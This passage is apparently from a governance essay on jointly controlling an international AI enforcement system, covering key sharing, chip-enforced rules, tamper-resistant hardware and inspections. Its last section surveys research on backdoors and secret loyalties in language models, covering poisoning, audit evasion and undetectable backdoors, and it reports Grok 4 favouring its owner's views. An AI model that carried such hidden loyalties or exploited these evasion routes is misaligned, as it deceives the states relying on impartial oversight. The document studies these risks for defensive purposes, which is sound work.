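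Any six of the nine founders could decrypt the model, so the United States would need five partners to do so. Blocking decryption would take four founders. The United States can veto a vote under the plan, but it could not block decryption alone. If it vetoed using the model, six of the other eight founders would still have enough keys to decrypt it.

The regime would have to decide which rule it meant. It could make the keys match the voting rule by splitting the secret into two parts, giving one to the United States and sharing the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five could recover it. Decryption would then require the United States and five others, which would restore the American veto. Shamir also describes giving people unequal numbers of shares, with three for a company's president, two for each vice-president and one for each executive. If three shares are required,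 the president can act alone, much as a member with a large enough voting share could.

A count of governments is also a poor measure of their independence. If the United States could rely on its four Five Eyes partners, it would need only one more share, from any of the other four founders. It might get that share by persuading one of them, or by spying on one with weak security.

Shamir's scheme offers some protection against theft, because the members can replace all the shares without changing the secret. They do this by choosing a new random curve that starts from the same number. Shares from different sets can't be combined, so a thief who stole three shares before a replacement and three after it couldn't recover the secret. But a state that leaves the regime keeps its old share unless it chooses to destroy it, and six old shares from the same set would still work.

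Under the 6-of-9 rule, six governments could still recover the model if the other three lost their shares or refused to use them, but a fourth loss would make it permanently unreadable. Lowering the threshold to five would protect against four losses, but would also let the Five Eyes members decrypt the model by themselves.

Splitting the keys doesn't help if someone already has an unencrypted copy of the weights. The company that trains the model has all the weights before anyone encrypts them, and the possible developers that Forethought mentions (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American-owned. The other founders would need good evidence that the developer had erased every unencrypted copy.

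### A running model has to be decrypted

Secret sharing protects a model in storage. Running the model in the ordinary way requires decrypting it, which puts the complete weights in the memory of machines in a particular building. Anyone who can read that memory can make a copy that can be used without further consent. The founders cannot undo this by withdrawing their consent, because Shamir's scheme cannot make a recovered secret unreadable again.

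An enforcement AI would monitor data centres continuously, so its weights would be decrypted nearly all the time, and the founders' keys would protect it mainly before deployment. The keys would give much more protection to an AI that members kept in reserve for emergencies. Requiring a threshold signature on every order would restrict only the official copy, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the software that checks signatures.

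The founders could make the AI's permission to run expire unless they renew it. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that could decrypt a model only if they were on an approved list. Combining these chips with expiring licences would let the founders renew their consent every week, for example. If the host state took over the data centre, the AI would stop within a week unless enough other founders signed the next licence. But four founders could also stop it in peacetime by not signing, and one of them might be hiding a forbidden training run. The method also assumes that the chips keep the weights inside and enforce the expiry date even when their owner has a strong motive to break them open.

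### What computing on encrypted data costs

The other option is to never decrypt the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In multi-party computation, several parties each hold a share of every number and compute the result by exchanging messages. As *SecureRouter* (2026) explains, this protects a model's weights as well as the user's data. Multi-party computation comes closest to joint command, because several governments could run a model that none of them possessed.

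Both methods are still extremely slow. *Cerium* (2025) measured how long Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, takes to read an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing with newer methods. *Cachemir* (2026) measured how long the model takes to write one token. For multi-party computation, the review *From Models to Services* (2026) cites PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters.

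| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | Read 128 tokens | One Nvidia B200 chip | 241 seconds |
| *Cerium* | Read 128 tokens | Eight B200 chips | 43 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | One Nvidia H100 chip | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | One H100 chip | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | Eight H100 chips | 25.3 seconds |
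| *Cachemir* | Write one token | GPU implementation | 97 seconds |
| PUMA, in *From Models to Services* | Write one token | Three parties | About 5 minutes |

*Cerium* reports that a single B200 reads the same prompt in 0.02 seconds without encryption, so encryption made the task about 12,000 times slower on that chip. The November 2026 results from You and colleagues are a large improvement, but their eight chips still took more than a thousand times as long as one B200 does without encryption. At PUMA's speed, an AI would need almost 17 hours to write a 200-token alert. An enforcement AI would probably also be far larger than any of these models.

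The figures for homomorphic encryption are too favourable in another way. Fan and colleagues keep the user's prompt secret but leave the model's weights unencrypted on the server, as is usual in this research. A regime would want the reverse, since its main concern is that the host might copy the weights. Encrypting the weights as well is possible in principle, but many calculations that now combine an encrypted number with a plain one would then combine two encrypted numbers, which takes more computation.

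Multi-party computation hides the weights, but the faster versions assume that every party follows the protocol. *SecureRouter* makes this assumption, and PUMA's figure also depends on it. A state trying to capture the system would not follow the protocol, and versions that detect cheating are slower. For now, a regime could use these methods for short calculations, such as checking whether two secret totals match. It could not run its enforcement AI on them, so it would have to rely on expiring permissions and chips that resist tampering.

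### Rules that several states must sign

Keys can also control changes to the rules inside other people's chips. In the flexHEG design, a security processor beside each AI chip checks every update to those rules before installing it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write the check as a short program. The processor has a list of authorised signers and a required number of signatures, *k*. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, counts each signer once, and installs the update if it finds *k* valid signatures.

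Each state adds its own signature to an update instead of contributing part of a shared one, so everyone can see which states approved it. Proving that a state did not sign something is harder, because it would probably take evidence from every device that holds the state's key. The program can require more signatures for a complete new system than for a small adjustment, such as moving a limit within an agreed range.

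An update can also change the list of signers. This is useful when a state joins or needs to replace a lost key, but it could allow capture. If any update needed only six of nine signatures, six states could remove the other three from the list. The regime would need a higher threshold for changing the list than for changing ordinary rules, perhaps unanimity.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a basic scheme for international use:

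1. The factory stores the public keys of the approvers in each security processor. The approvers are major states, or groups of states, whose signatures every rule change requires.
2. The approvers negotiate an update, which contains the rules and a lifetime of perhaps three months, and all of them sign it.
3. Chip owners install the update. A clock inside each device tracks how much of the lifetime is left.
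4. If the lifetime runs out before the owner has installed a new update, the chip stops working.
5. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current ones.

Each version expires so that owners can't ignore stricter rules and every chip gets security fixes. The first versions might last only a month because they are likely to contain more mistakes.

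Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because it stops a group of states from turning the rules against one member. But unanimity also lets the approver least worried about AI limit how strict the rules can be, since nothing passes without its consent. Adding approvers makes abuse less likely but slows agreement. To give smaller states a reason to take part, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could act as one approver.

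The alternative is *k*-of-*n* voting, in which a majority or supermajority can change the rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that the winning side could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or press the leading AI developer to share its technology. They therefore expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block changes alone, which seems right. That would take *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, but that would leave the others with exactly the *k* votes they need.) The enforcement regime would then have the same problem as one with a 52% shareholder, because a single member could block any change.

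### Hostage-taking and the problems with each remedy

Without step 5, any approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next update. It could use that threat to demand trade concessions or a weaker rule for its own companies, and the pressure on the others would grow as the expiry date approached. Normally the state making the threat would lose its own chips too. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the mechanism, because it could refuse to sign and keep its own data centres running while its rivals' stopped. The dominant member would be the most likely to find such a workaround, since it would have the most engineers and probably the most chips to experiment on.

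Extensions reduce the danger, but they create a way to cheat. Suppose one approver's signature is enough to extend the old rules. All the approvers agree on a stricter update after new evidence of danger, and most data centres install it. One approver then secretly signs an extension of the old rules and uses them in some of its own data centres. Chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists.

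Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extension harder but hostage-taking easier. If any *e* of the *a* approvers can extend the rules, then *e* approvers together can secretly keep the old rules alive, and *a* − *e* + 1 can prevent an extension. The two numbers add up to *a* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With five approvers and a majority rule, either abuse takes three states. If four signatures are required, secret extension takes four states but hostage-taking takes only two. A regime with three major powers is especially fragile, because under majority rule any two of them could threaten to let the chips expire unless the third gave way.

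Other defences try to expose the secret extension. Chips could sign statements of what software they are running, known as attestation, and inspectors could compare these with the latest update. Rollback protection would stop owners from returning to an older version after a check. The design for licensing exported chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) does this with a counter that never goes down and marks the oldest version a chip may run. But the counter only helps after an owner has installed the new version. A state could leave some chips on the old version and claim they were lost in transit. If everyone else had updated and could not go back, that state would be the only one still able to break the new rules.

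Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should also need a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest version it may run. Chips on an older version would then stop when their current licence expired. With three-month licences, an owner could still ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but burden operators, particularly those who keep their chips off the internet for security. For them, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let licences in but no information out.

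Licensing chips raises the same problem, because somebody has to sign the licences. Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a country's chips could be shut down only if all of those states refused to license them. This protects every member from being cut off by a rival, but it also lets the dominant member exempt itself from enforcement by licensing its own chips indefinitely, whatever the others have found in its data centres. Requiring signatures from several states would prevent this, but those states could then use their signatures to bargain.

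A more direct defence would make double signing impossible. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's private key in its own flexHEG processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research. The processor would have to create the key itself, because a state with a spare copy could sign a conflicting version elsewhere. If the processor broke down, the approver could not sign, so the system would need a replacement procedure that a dishonest state couldn't exploit.

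Fallback rules would make a deadlock less disruptive. A chip whose update had expired would switch to a restrictive set of permanent rules instead of stopping. It might still run small computations, or models that the approvers had already declared safe. Hospitals and businesses could keep using their existing AI while governments argued about new training runs. States might then accept *k*-of-*n* voting without a veto, since losing a vote would harm them less.

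Early flexHEG chips probably could not support fallback rules, which Aarne and Petrie consider technically very difficult. It is also hard to choose how much the fallback should permit. If it permits too much, a state can ignore the regime and operate under the fallback, and if it is too strict, expiry is almost as damaging as a shutdown. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback rules without the chip owners' cooperation. Better training methods could make the flaw worse over time by letting a dangerous model fit within a limit that had once seemed safe.

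Fallback rules would not fully protect the members from hostage-taking either. A state might be able to run its existing models for years, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to find indefinite exclusion from frontier research unacceptable. An approver that could do such research outside the system would still gain from a deadlock, and its lead would grow as the deadlock continued.

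## Do the keys still bind a member that has the machines?

A state that holds a key but no machines can only sign an order or refuse to sign it. A state that hosts the machines can also cut the network, so that the machines receive no orders and the other members receive no reports. It can replace the engineers on duty with its own people and open the equipment. It also has unlimited time, so it could ruin forty-nine machines while learning how they work and then use what it learned on the fiftieth.

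Expiring licences would limit what a host gains by cutting the network, but opening the equipment is harder to defend against. Every signature check runs on hardware, and a state that can alter the hardware may be able to remove the check or read the secret it relies on. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state cheating in secret could assign hundreds of specialists to this, and that one openly breaking a treaty could use thousands. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which they cite as one of the larger known deceptions of this kind, needed only dozens of employees.

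Two sets of machines need protection. The enforcement AI would run in a few buildings, where the host might want to copy it or take it over. The AI chips it polices would be spread across every member's data centres, and their owners might want to free them from the rules.

### How a sealed chip would defend itself

Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG design would place the security processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could inspect everything going in or out. The processor would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices could read it, and it would hold a private key for signing attestations. Anyone who extracted that key could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed chip.

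The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see if somebody has opened it, or tamper-responsive. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a conductive mesh in its walls, and wipes its secrets when they detect a break-in. It can also blow microscopic fuses that leave the AI chip permanently useless. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone unplugs the machine. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the security processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely and use it as a hidden off-switch.

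Tamper evidence may be enough if the regime only needs to verify what its members are doing, because a state cheating in secret has to worry that inspectors will find broken seals. It is not enough for rules that the chips must enforce in the future. A state that has decided to leave the treaty openly doesn't care what inspectors will find, so the chip has to disable itself before that state can remove its restrictions.

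Cooling and repairs make this harder. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure without leaving a way in. AI hardware also fails often. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run by Meta on 16,000 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Failed parts stay broken unless technicians may open the enclosures, and then the host can disguise tampering as maintenance. A larger enclosure could contain spare chips, but an attacker who got into it would reach many chips at once.

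The enclosure is also the part whose security is hardest to prove. In his talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who originated the design, recalls a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which showed that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. Physical defences are much harder to prove secure in this way. Petrie and Aarne judge that the best existing enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states probably can do it. They cannot estimate the cost per device, which matters a great deal because if each chip took a laboratory a month, a state might steal a model but could hardly free a million chips.

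### What exists in 2026

Companies already sell attestation. Nvidia explains on its developer website that its service compares signed measurements from the AI chip and the main processor with a record of the expected measurements. If they match, the owner can release secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts a model. The check typically happens once, when the machine starts up. An enforcement AI might run for months without restarting, so the members would need to repeat the check.

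They would also need to agree on who checks the chips. If Nvidia alone vouched for them, every member would depend on an American company. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory could publish its own list of genuine devices' public keys, and anyone could compare the lists.

Encryption between chips has improved quickly. In April 2025 Nvidia's protection covered only a single server, which is too little for the largest models. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts all the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. However, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) describes protection by secure processors across the field as workable for smaller models but not yet for those at the frontier.

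Small cryptographic devices have had tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, but those devices produce far less heat. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS-140, the US standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model.

No complete flexHEG appears to have been built yet. The one prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use in detail, which can help identify what a chip is doing but can't stop it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), commercial attestation still falls well short of attestation that could withstand a state with physical access, though the gap is narrowing. The paper also lists open questions about requiring several parties to approve a training run, including what should happen if one of them doesn't respond.

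*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes another design, which would spread thousands of small security blocks through the AI chip. These blocks would have to authorise the chip's operation, so disabling any one of them would achieve little. They could require approval from several parties. This too is only a proposal, and it would need the chip designers' help.

None of this could be ready quickly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building flexHEG into new chips would take one to four years, and that these chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the process would finish between about mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips might take two to four years if it went smoothly, and a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years.

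### Attacks on commercial secure processors

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks, both disclosed in 2025, that extract secrets from the protected areas of commercial processors. Each requires physical access, since the attacker must install equipment on the machine. The weakness is in the hardware, so a software update cannot remove its cause.

*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected against such attacks. This is reassuring for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, whose guards keep attackers out. But in a jointly governed system, the most dangerous attacker may be the host state, and the guards may answer to it.

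According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in April 2025 that its system was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. That is a reasonable limit for a commercial product, whose buyers mostly worry about criminals and other customers on the same machines. They add that chip companies hurry to release new products and that buyers are poorly placed to judge how secure those products are. A regime that relied on these products would be using them against an opponent they were not designed to resist.

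### Hardware for rivals that distrust each other

Even an excellent enclosure would not help if the state that designed it had left a way in. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They think such weaknesses could be even harder to notice in physical defences. The rivals could guard against this by designing the hardware together and making each other justify every choice. For rivals that cannot cooperate that closely, Aarne and Petrie suggest three other arrangements.

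Each bloc could supply its own security processor for every device. Both processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor alone would achieve nothing, because the Chinese processor would not produce the same output. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. This might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable.

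A drawback of duplicate processors is that either bloc can stop the device by making its own processor give a different result, so each has a veto over every computation. A third processor and a two-out-of-three rule would remove that veto, but two suppliers acting together could then control the device.

The circuit that compares the processors' answers needs protection too, so each bloc could build an enclosure for it, one inside the other. An attacker would have to get through both, so a bloc that had weakened its own would still face its rival's. But nesting makes cooling and repairs harder, and both enclosures must survive attack by a state that may have spent years studying them.

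The last arrangement is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips. China would try to make an enclosure that American engineers couldn't open, and the United States would do the same for Chinese chips. Each would have good reason to do this well. Aarne and Petrie don't think this would work for the security processor, because the bloc that designed the processor might hide a flaw in the licensing system and use that flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

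The same idea could be useful for the enforcement AI's own machines. If the machines were in the United States, the other members could design and install the enclosures, since they would suffer most from a weak one. The Americans would need some assurance that the enclosures contained no listening devices or means of sabotage. They could examine randomly chosen samples, but doing so would also teach them more about how to open the rest.

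### What a random inspection would catch

Manufacturing can introduce faults even when the design is sound. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. The inspectors would check how each device behaves, trigger its self-disablement, and compare detailed images of its chip with the approved design.

If *n* devices have been altered and inspectors test a fraction *p* of all devices, the chance of selecting at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column shows how many devices they would have to test for a 95% chance.

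| Altered devices | Chance of selecting at least one when testing 1 in 1,000 | Share to test for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.03% |

These figures hold only if the test always detects an altered device. If it detected only half of altered devices, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to 39%.

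Testing many more devices would be expensive, because a full test destroys the device. In an order of 100,000 chips, testing one in a thousand would destroy 100, worth about $3 million at roughly $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It. If ten of the chips had been altered, a 95% chance of finding at least one would require destroying about 26,000, worth some $800 million.

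How large the sample must be depends on what the cheat wants to do. At half their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 23 days to reach the treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred would take nearly eight months, and the inspection would probably miss them. Newer chips would be faster. But a state that wanted to compete at the frontier would need many thousands of chips, and sampling would almost certainly expose an operation of that size if the cheating took place in the factory.

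Inspecting a sample of devices offers almost no protection against the theft of a model. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough, because other devices could mistake it for a genuine one and send it the model. If inspectors checked one device in every thousand, they would miss the compromised one 999 times out of 1,000. Finding the device after the model had left the protected system would not recover the model.

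A factory inspection also can't detect what the host does later. Aarne and Petrie propose adding random visits to data centres, tamper-resistant cameras and logs of every period when a device was switched off. Owners would have to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. A government could still report a few chips as lost in transit and take them to a laboratory.

The enforcement AI would run on relatively few machines, so the members could watch every one instead of a sample and keep their own engineers on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access by inspectors can often make up for technology that isn't ready. This could work well in normal times, but the inspectors need the host's permission to stay. If the host expelled them, the other members would at least know that something was wrong. The machines would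 then have to withstand tampering by the host, without inspectors present, for as long as the host kept trying.

### When one member secretly escapes the rules

The worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe combines a technical flaw with a veto. Suppose every member's chips enforce a limit on training, and every approver must sign any change to the rules. One member secretly finds a flaw that lets it remove the limit from many of its own chips, perhaps through software and without opening any enclosure. It begins training models above the limit while everyone else's chips still enforce it.

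The other members eventually notice the cheating and want to lift the limit on their own chips. The cheating member refuses to sign, so the old rules stay in force. Its veto, which was meant to protect it from abuse by the majority, now lets it hold the majority to rules it has escaped.

Letting a smaller group extend the current rules does not solve this, because the other members' chips would stay under the old limit. To escape it, they would have to find a flaw of their own to exploit or make new chips without the restrictions. Both take time, and the cheating member's lead would grow in the meantime.

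The regime could include an emergency release that didn't need every approver's signature. If seven of nine members could suspend the limit, a single cheat could not hold the others to it. But seven members could also suspend it because they had lost patience with the treaty, so nobody could rely on the rules to last. The threshold would have to be low enough that a cheat and its closest allies could not block the release, but high enough that an ordinary political quarrel would not lead to one. It is hard to see how the members could be sure of both, especially if the member most likely to cheat also had the most allies.

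Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this outcome might make chip-enforced rules unacceptable to important states. The dominant member would worry the others most because it is the most likely to find such a flaw.

### Is verification safer?

Aarne and Petrie tend to prefer agreements based on verification. Chips would report what they were doing but would not stop their owners from breaking the rules. If one side caught the other cheating, it could remove its own limits at once. The cheater would therefore gain a smaller lead than under chip-enforced rules, which would reduce the temptation to cheat.

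The argument depends on how soon the other states detect cheating. A state that had stolen the attestation keys could send false reports, and its rivals might go on obeying the rules voluntarily. Until they found out, they would be no better off than if their chips had forced them to obey. To be safer than forced compliance, verification therefore needs inspectors and intelligence agencies as well as trustworthy chips.

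A verification agreement can also collapse suddenly once the cheating is known, because every member would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for dangerous training. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this, and it is a serious weakness if the treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Chip-enforced rules might give governments time to negotiate, because most chips would remain limited even after one member had escaped them.

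They also say verification would be dangerous if a brief violation could give the cheat a decisive advantage before anyone responded. In 2025 they thought this would have to happen within hours, which did not seem particularly plausible to them. A large data centre could exceed a legal limit on training that quickly, but this is very different from gaining a decisive military or economic lead. That distinction becomes less reassuring as AI comes closer to improving itself without human help.

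Their analysis also assumes two major rivals, both able to resume the race. That fits the United States and China fairly well but fits the Netherlands or New Zealand badly, since neither could answer American cheating with its own frontier AI programme. The freedom to drop the rules is of little use to these countries, and they might prefer chips that restrained the United States even imperfectly. They would have to weigh that against the risk that the restraints would last longer for everyone except the strongest member.

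Verification still seems the better choice for the policed chips in the near future, mainly because its hardware requirements are lower. Tamper-evident seals, cameras and resident inspectors could be in place years before self-disabling enclosures, and if they failed, the major powers would be left in roughly equal positions. The regime could reserve enforcement for narrower purposes. Aarne and Petrie suggest, for example, denying licences to chips whose owners report them missing, so that a government would gain less by hiding them.

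The machines that run the enforcement AI need stronger protection. Members who found a broken seal would know that the host had probably copied the AI, but they could not get the copy back. Even if the AI could only detect violations, not stop them, a state with a private copy could test disguised training runs against it until one went undetected. The machines would therefore need enclosures that destroy the secrets inside them during a break-in, and no available enclosure has been shown to do this against a determined host.

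## Could the state that trains the AI give it a hidden loyalty?

The draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" would limit the AI's model spec so that the AI is not "loyal to any single country or any single person". Forethought counts these limits as a major decision. However, a model spec only describes the developer's intentions, so a company could publish an impartial spec and still train the AI to favour its own government.

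Votes and keys would not protect the other members if that happened. If the AI reported every suspicious training run except those in one country, the council would never vote on the unreported runs, and the key holders would have no order to sign. Attestation would correctly confirm that the machines were running the approved model, because the favouritism was already in the model when the members approved it.

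Most researchers call a hidden loyalty a secret loyalty. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, such loyalties vary in when the AI acts and how its actions are chosen. The AI might favour its principal (the party it secretly serves) only after a particular signal, or it might look for opportunities in every interaction. It might take one fixed action or decide for itself what would help the principal most. The simplest kind is close to an ordinary backdoor, in which an attacker chooses both the trigger and the response it produces.

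In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations, although models may develop them soon. They think basic backdoors are already feasible. A basic backdoor would be enough to capture an enforcement AI. If the AI ignored any data centre whose records contained a certain phrase, the state that knew the phrase could train whatever it liked there.

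An AI may favour its developer without anyone planning it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it.

### Where a loyalty could enter

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Banerjee and Aarne think the main danger at both stages is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data.

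Surprisingly few examples can implant a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

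Loyalty is a much more complex behavior than producing gibberish. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to encourage extreme actions that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. This took about 60,000 example conversations, while training a fixed response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it and almost never when another politician was substituted. A state that controls the whole training process could easily supply 60,000 examples, but an outsider who can only plant documents on the web would find it harder.

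The model could also learn a hidden loyalty from the system that grades it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader that gave slightly better marks for overlooking one country's violations could teach the model to favour that country without any poisoned documents. The safety filters around the model are vulnerable too. The research agenda cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into such a filter.

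Every later update reopens all these routes. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could probably approve routine updates alone. The members might examine the first model for months and then accept its tenth revision after a few days of review, particularly if the revision fixed an urgent security problem.

### What auditors have managed to find

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The objective was to exploit flaws in the model's grading rather than to serve a country. Lamerton and Roger's summary of the work suggests that deep access to the model mattered. Methods that examined its internal workings could recover the hidden objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

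Lamerton and Roger's own audits used only conversation and similar outside tests. They tried five techniques, such as questioning the model or writing the start of its answer for it, with 30 attempts per technique on each model. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing, even if they knew what activated the loyalty. For auditors who knew the name, the best result was 5 successes in 30 attempts. In models trained on more diluted data, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts.

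Even a technique that succeeds only once in six attempts will probably expose the loyalty if auditors repeat it, and in an enforcement regime they would have a short list of suspects. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have something to look for because a loyalty serves someone in particular. With nine founders, auditors could show the AI the same evidence nine times, changing only the country's name, and compare its reports. This would catch a general bias towards one member, but it would miss a loyalty that also depended on a secret phrase unless the auditors guessed the phrase.

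Full access to a model's weights has so far given investigators limited help in finding hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model repeatedly, with ten guesses each time. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it used ordinary conversation and in 58.0% when it used the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals helped with some models but did worse than the best outside tests. Against the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%.

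The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger investigators might use the internal tools better. Research on probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, is also mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected models with hidden triggers, but also a test in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

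Better tools may not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details. The model otherwise works normally, and the bank wants to know whether it can detect the backdoor.

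Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results. The first is that a backdoor can be planted in any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. The key holder triggers the backdoor by hiding a digital signature in small details of the input. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Testing the model's behaviour therefore cannot reveal the backdoor, although somebody who read its code might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that this kind of backdoor can survive further training.

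The second result holds even against an auditor who has the weights and all the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and follows the agreed procedure, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers that start the process. To tell the resulting model from a clean one, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. But the proof covers only certain very simple networks.

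Later work has extended the second result. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues devised a backdoor for practical image classifiers, with a similar proof that even auditors who have all the weights can't detect it. It worked on more than 93% of triggered images in one standard collection and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers models whose makers have scrambled the code so that nobody can understand it. Choudhary and colleagues consider the required kind of scrambling impractical, and a regime could refuse to accept a scrambled model anyway.

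Nobody appears to have demonstrated a provably undetectable backdoor in the kind of large language model that would probably run an enforcement AI. But the results make it unsafe for member states to treat a clean audit as proof that the AI is loyal to all of them. They would also need evidence of how the model was made.

### Supervising the training together

The most direct remedy is for the members to train the AI jointly. They would agree on the data, code and graders, and no engineer could change any of these without approval from other countries' staff. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar precautions within a single company, including strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter.

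Joint supervision can deal with tampered random numbers quite well. Each member secretly chooses a number and publishes an encrypted commitment to it, so that it can't change the number later. The members then reveal their numbers, add them together, divide the total by a large agreed number and keep the remainder. If at least one member chose at random, the remainder is random too, whatever the others did. A member that disliked the remainder could refuse to reveal its number, so the rules would need to penalise refusal and prevent repeated restarts.

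Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that a trainer has followed the agreed procedure. Producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also assumes that everyone knows the correct procedure and that the trainer supplies only computing power. But a regime would probably hire a company for its expertise, and the other members would depend on that company to explain why it chose certain data or graded answers a certain way.

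Whether inspectors can find poisoned training data depends partly on how much data there is. The 13-billion-parameter models in the poisoning study trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or some 155 million documents as long as the poisoned ones. If 250 of those were poisoned, inspectors would need to check 1.8 million at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An AI could easily read that many documents, though people could not.

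Recognising the poisoned document is harder. Lamerton and Roger had an AI rate samples of 100 training conversations. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, it gave its highest rating to three conversations, one of which was poisoned. This would be enough to start an investigation, but the poisoning was obvious because it encouraged violence and sabotage. According to the research agenda, harmless-looking data can also transmit a model's traits, and an attacker could split the poisoning between two stages so that neither looks suspicious alone.

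### Keeping a record that others can replay

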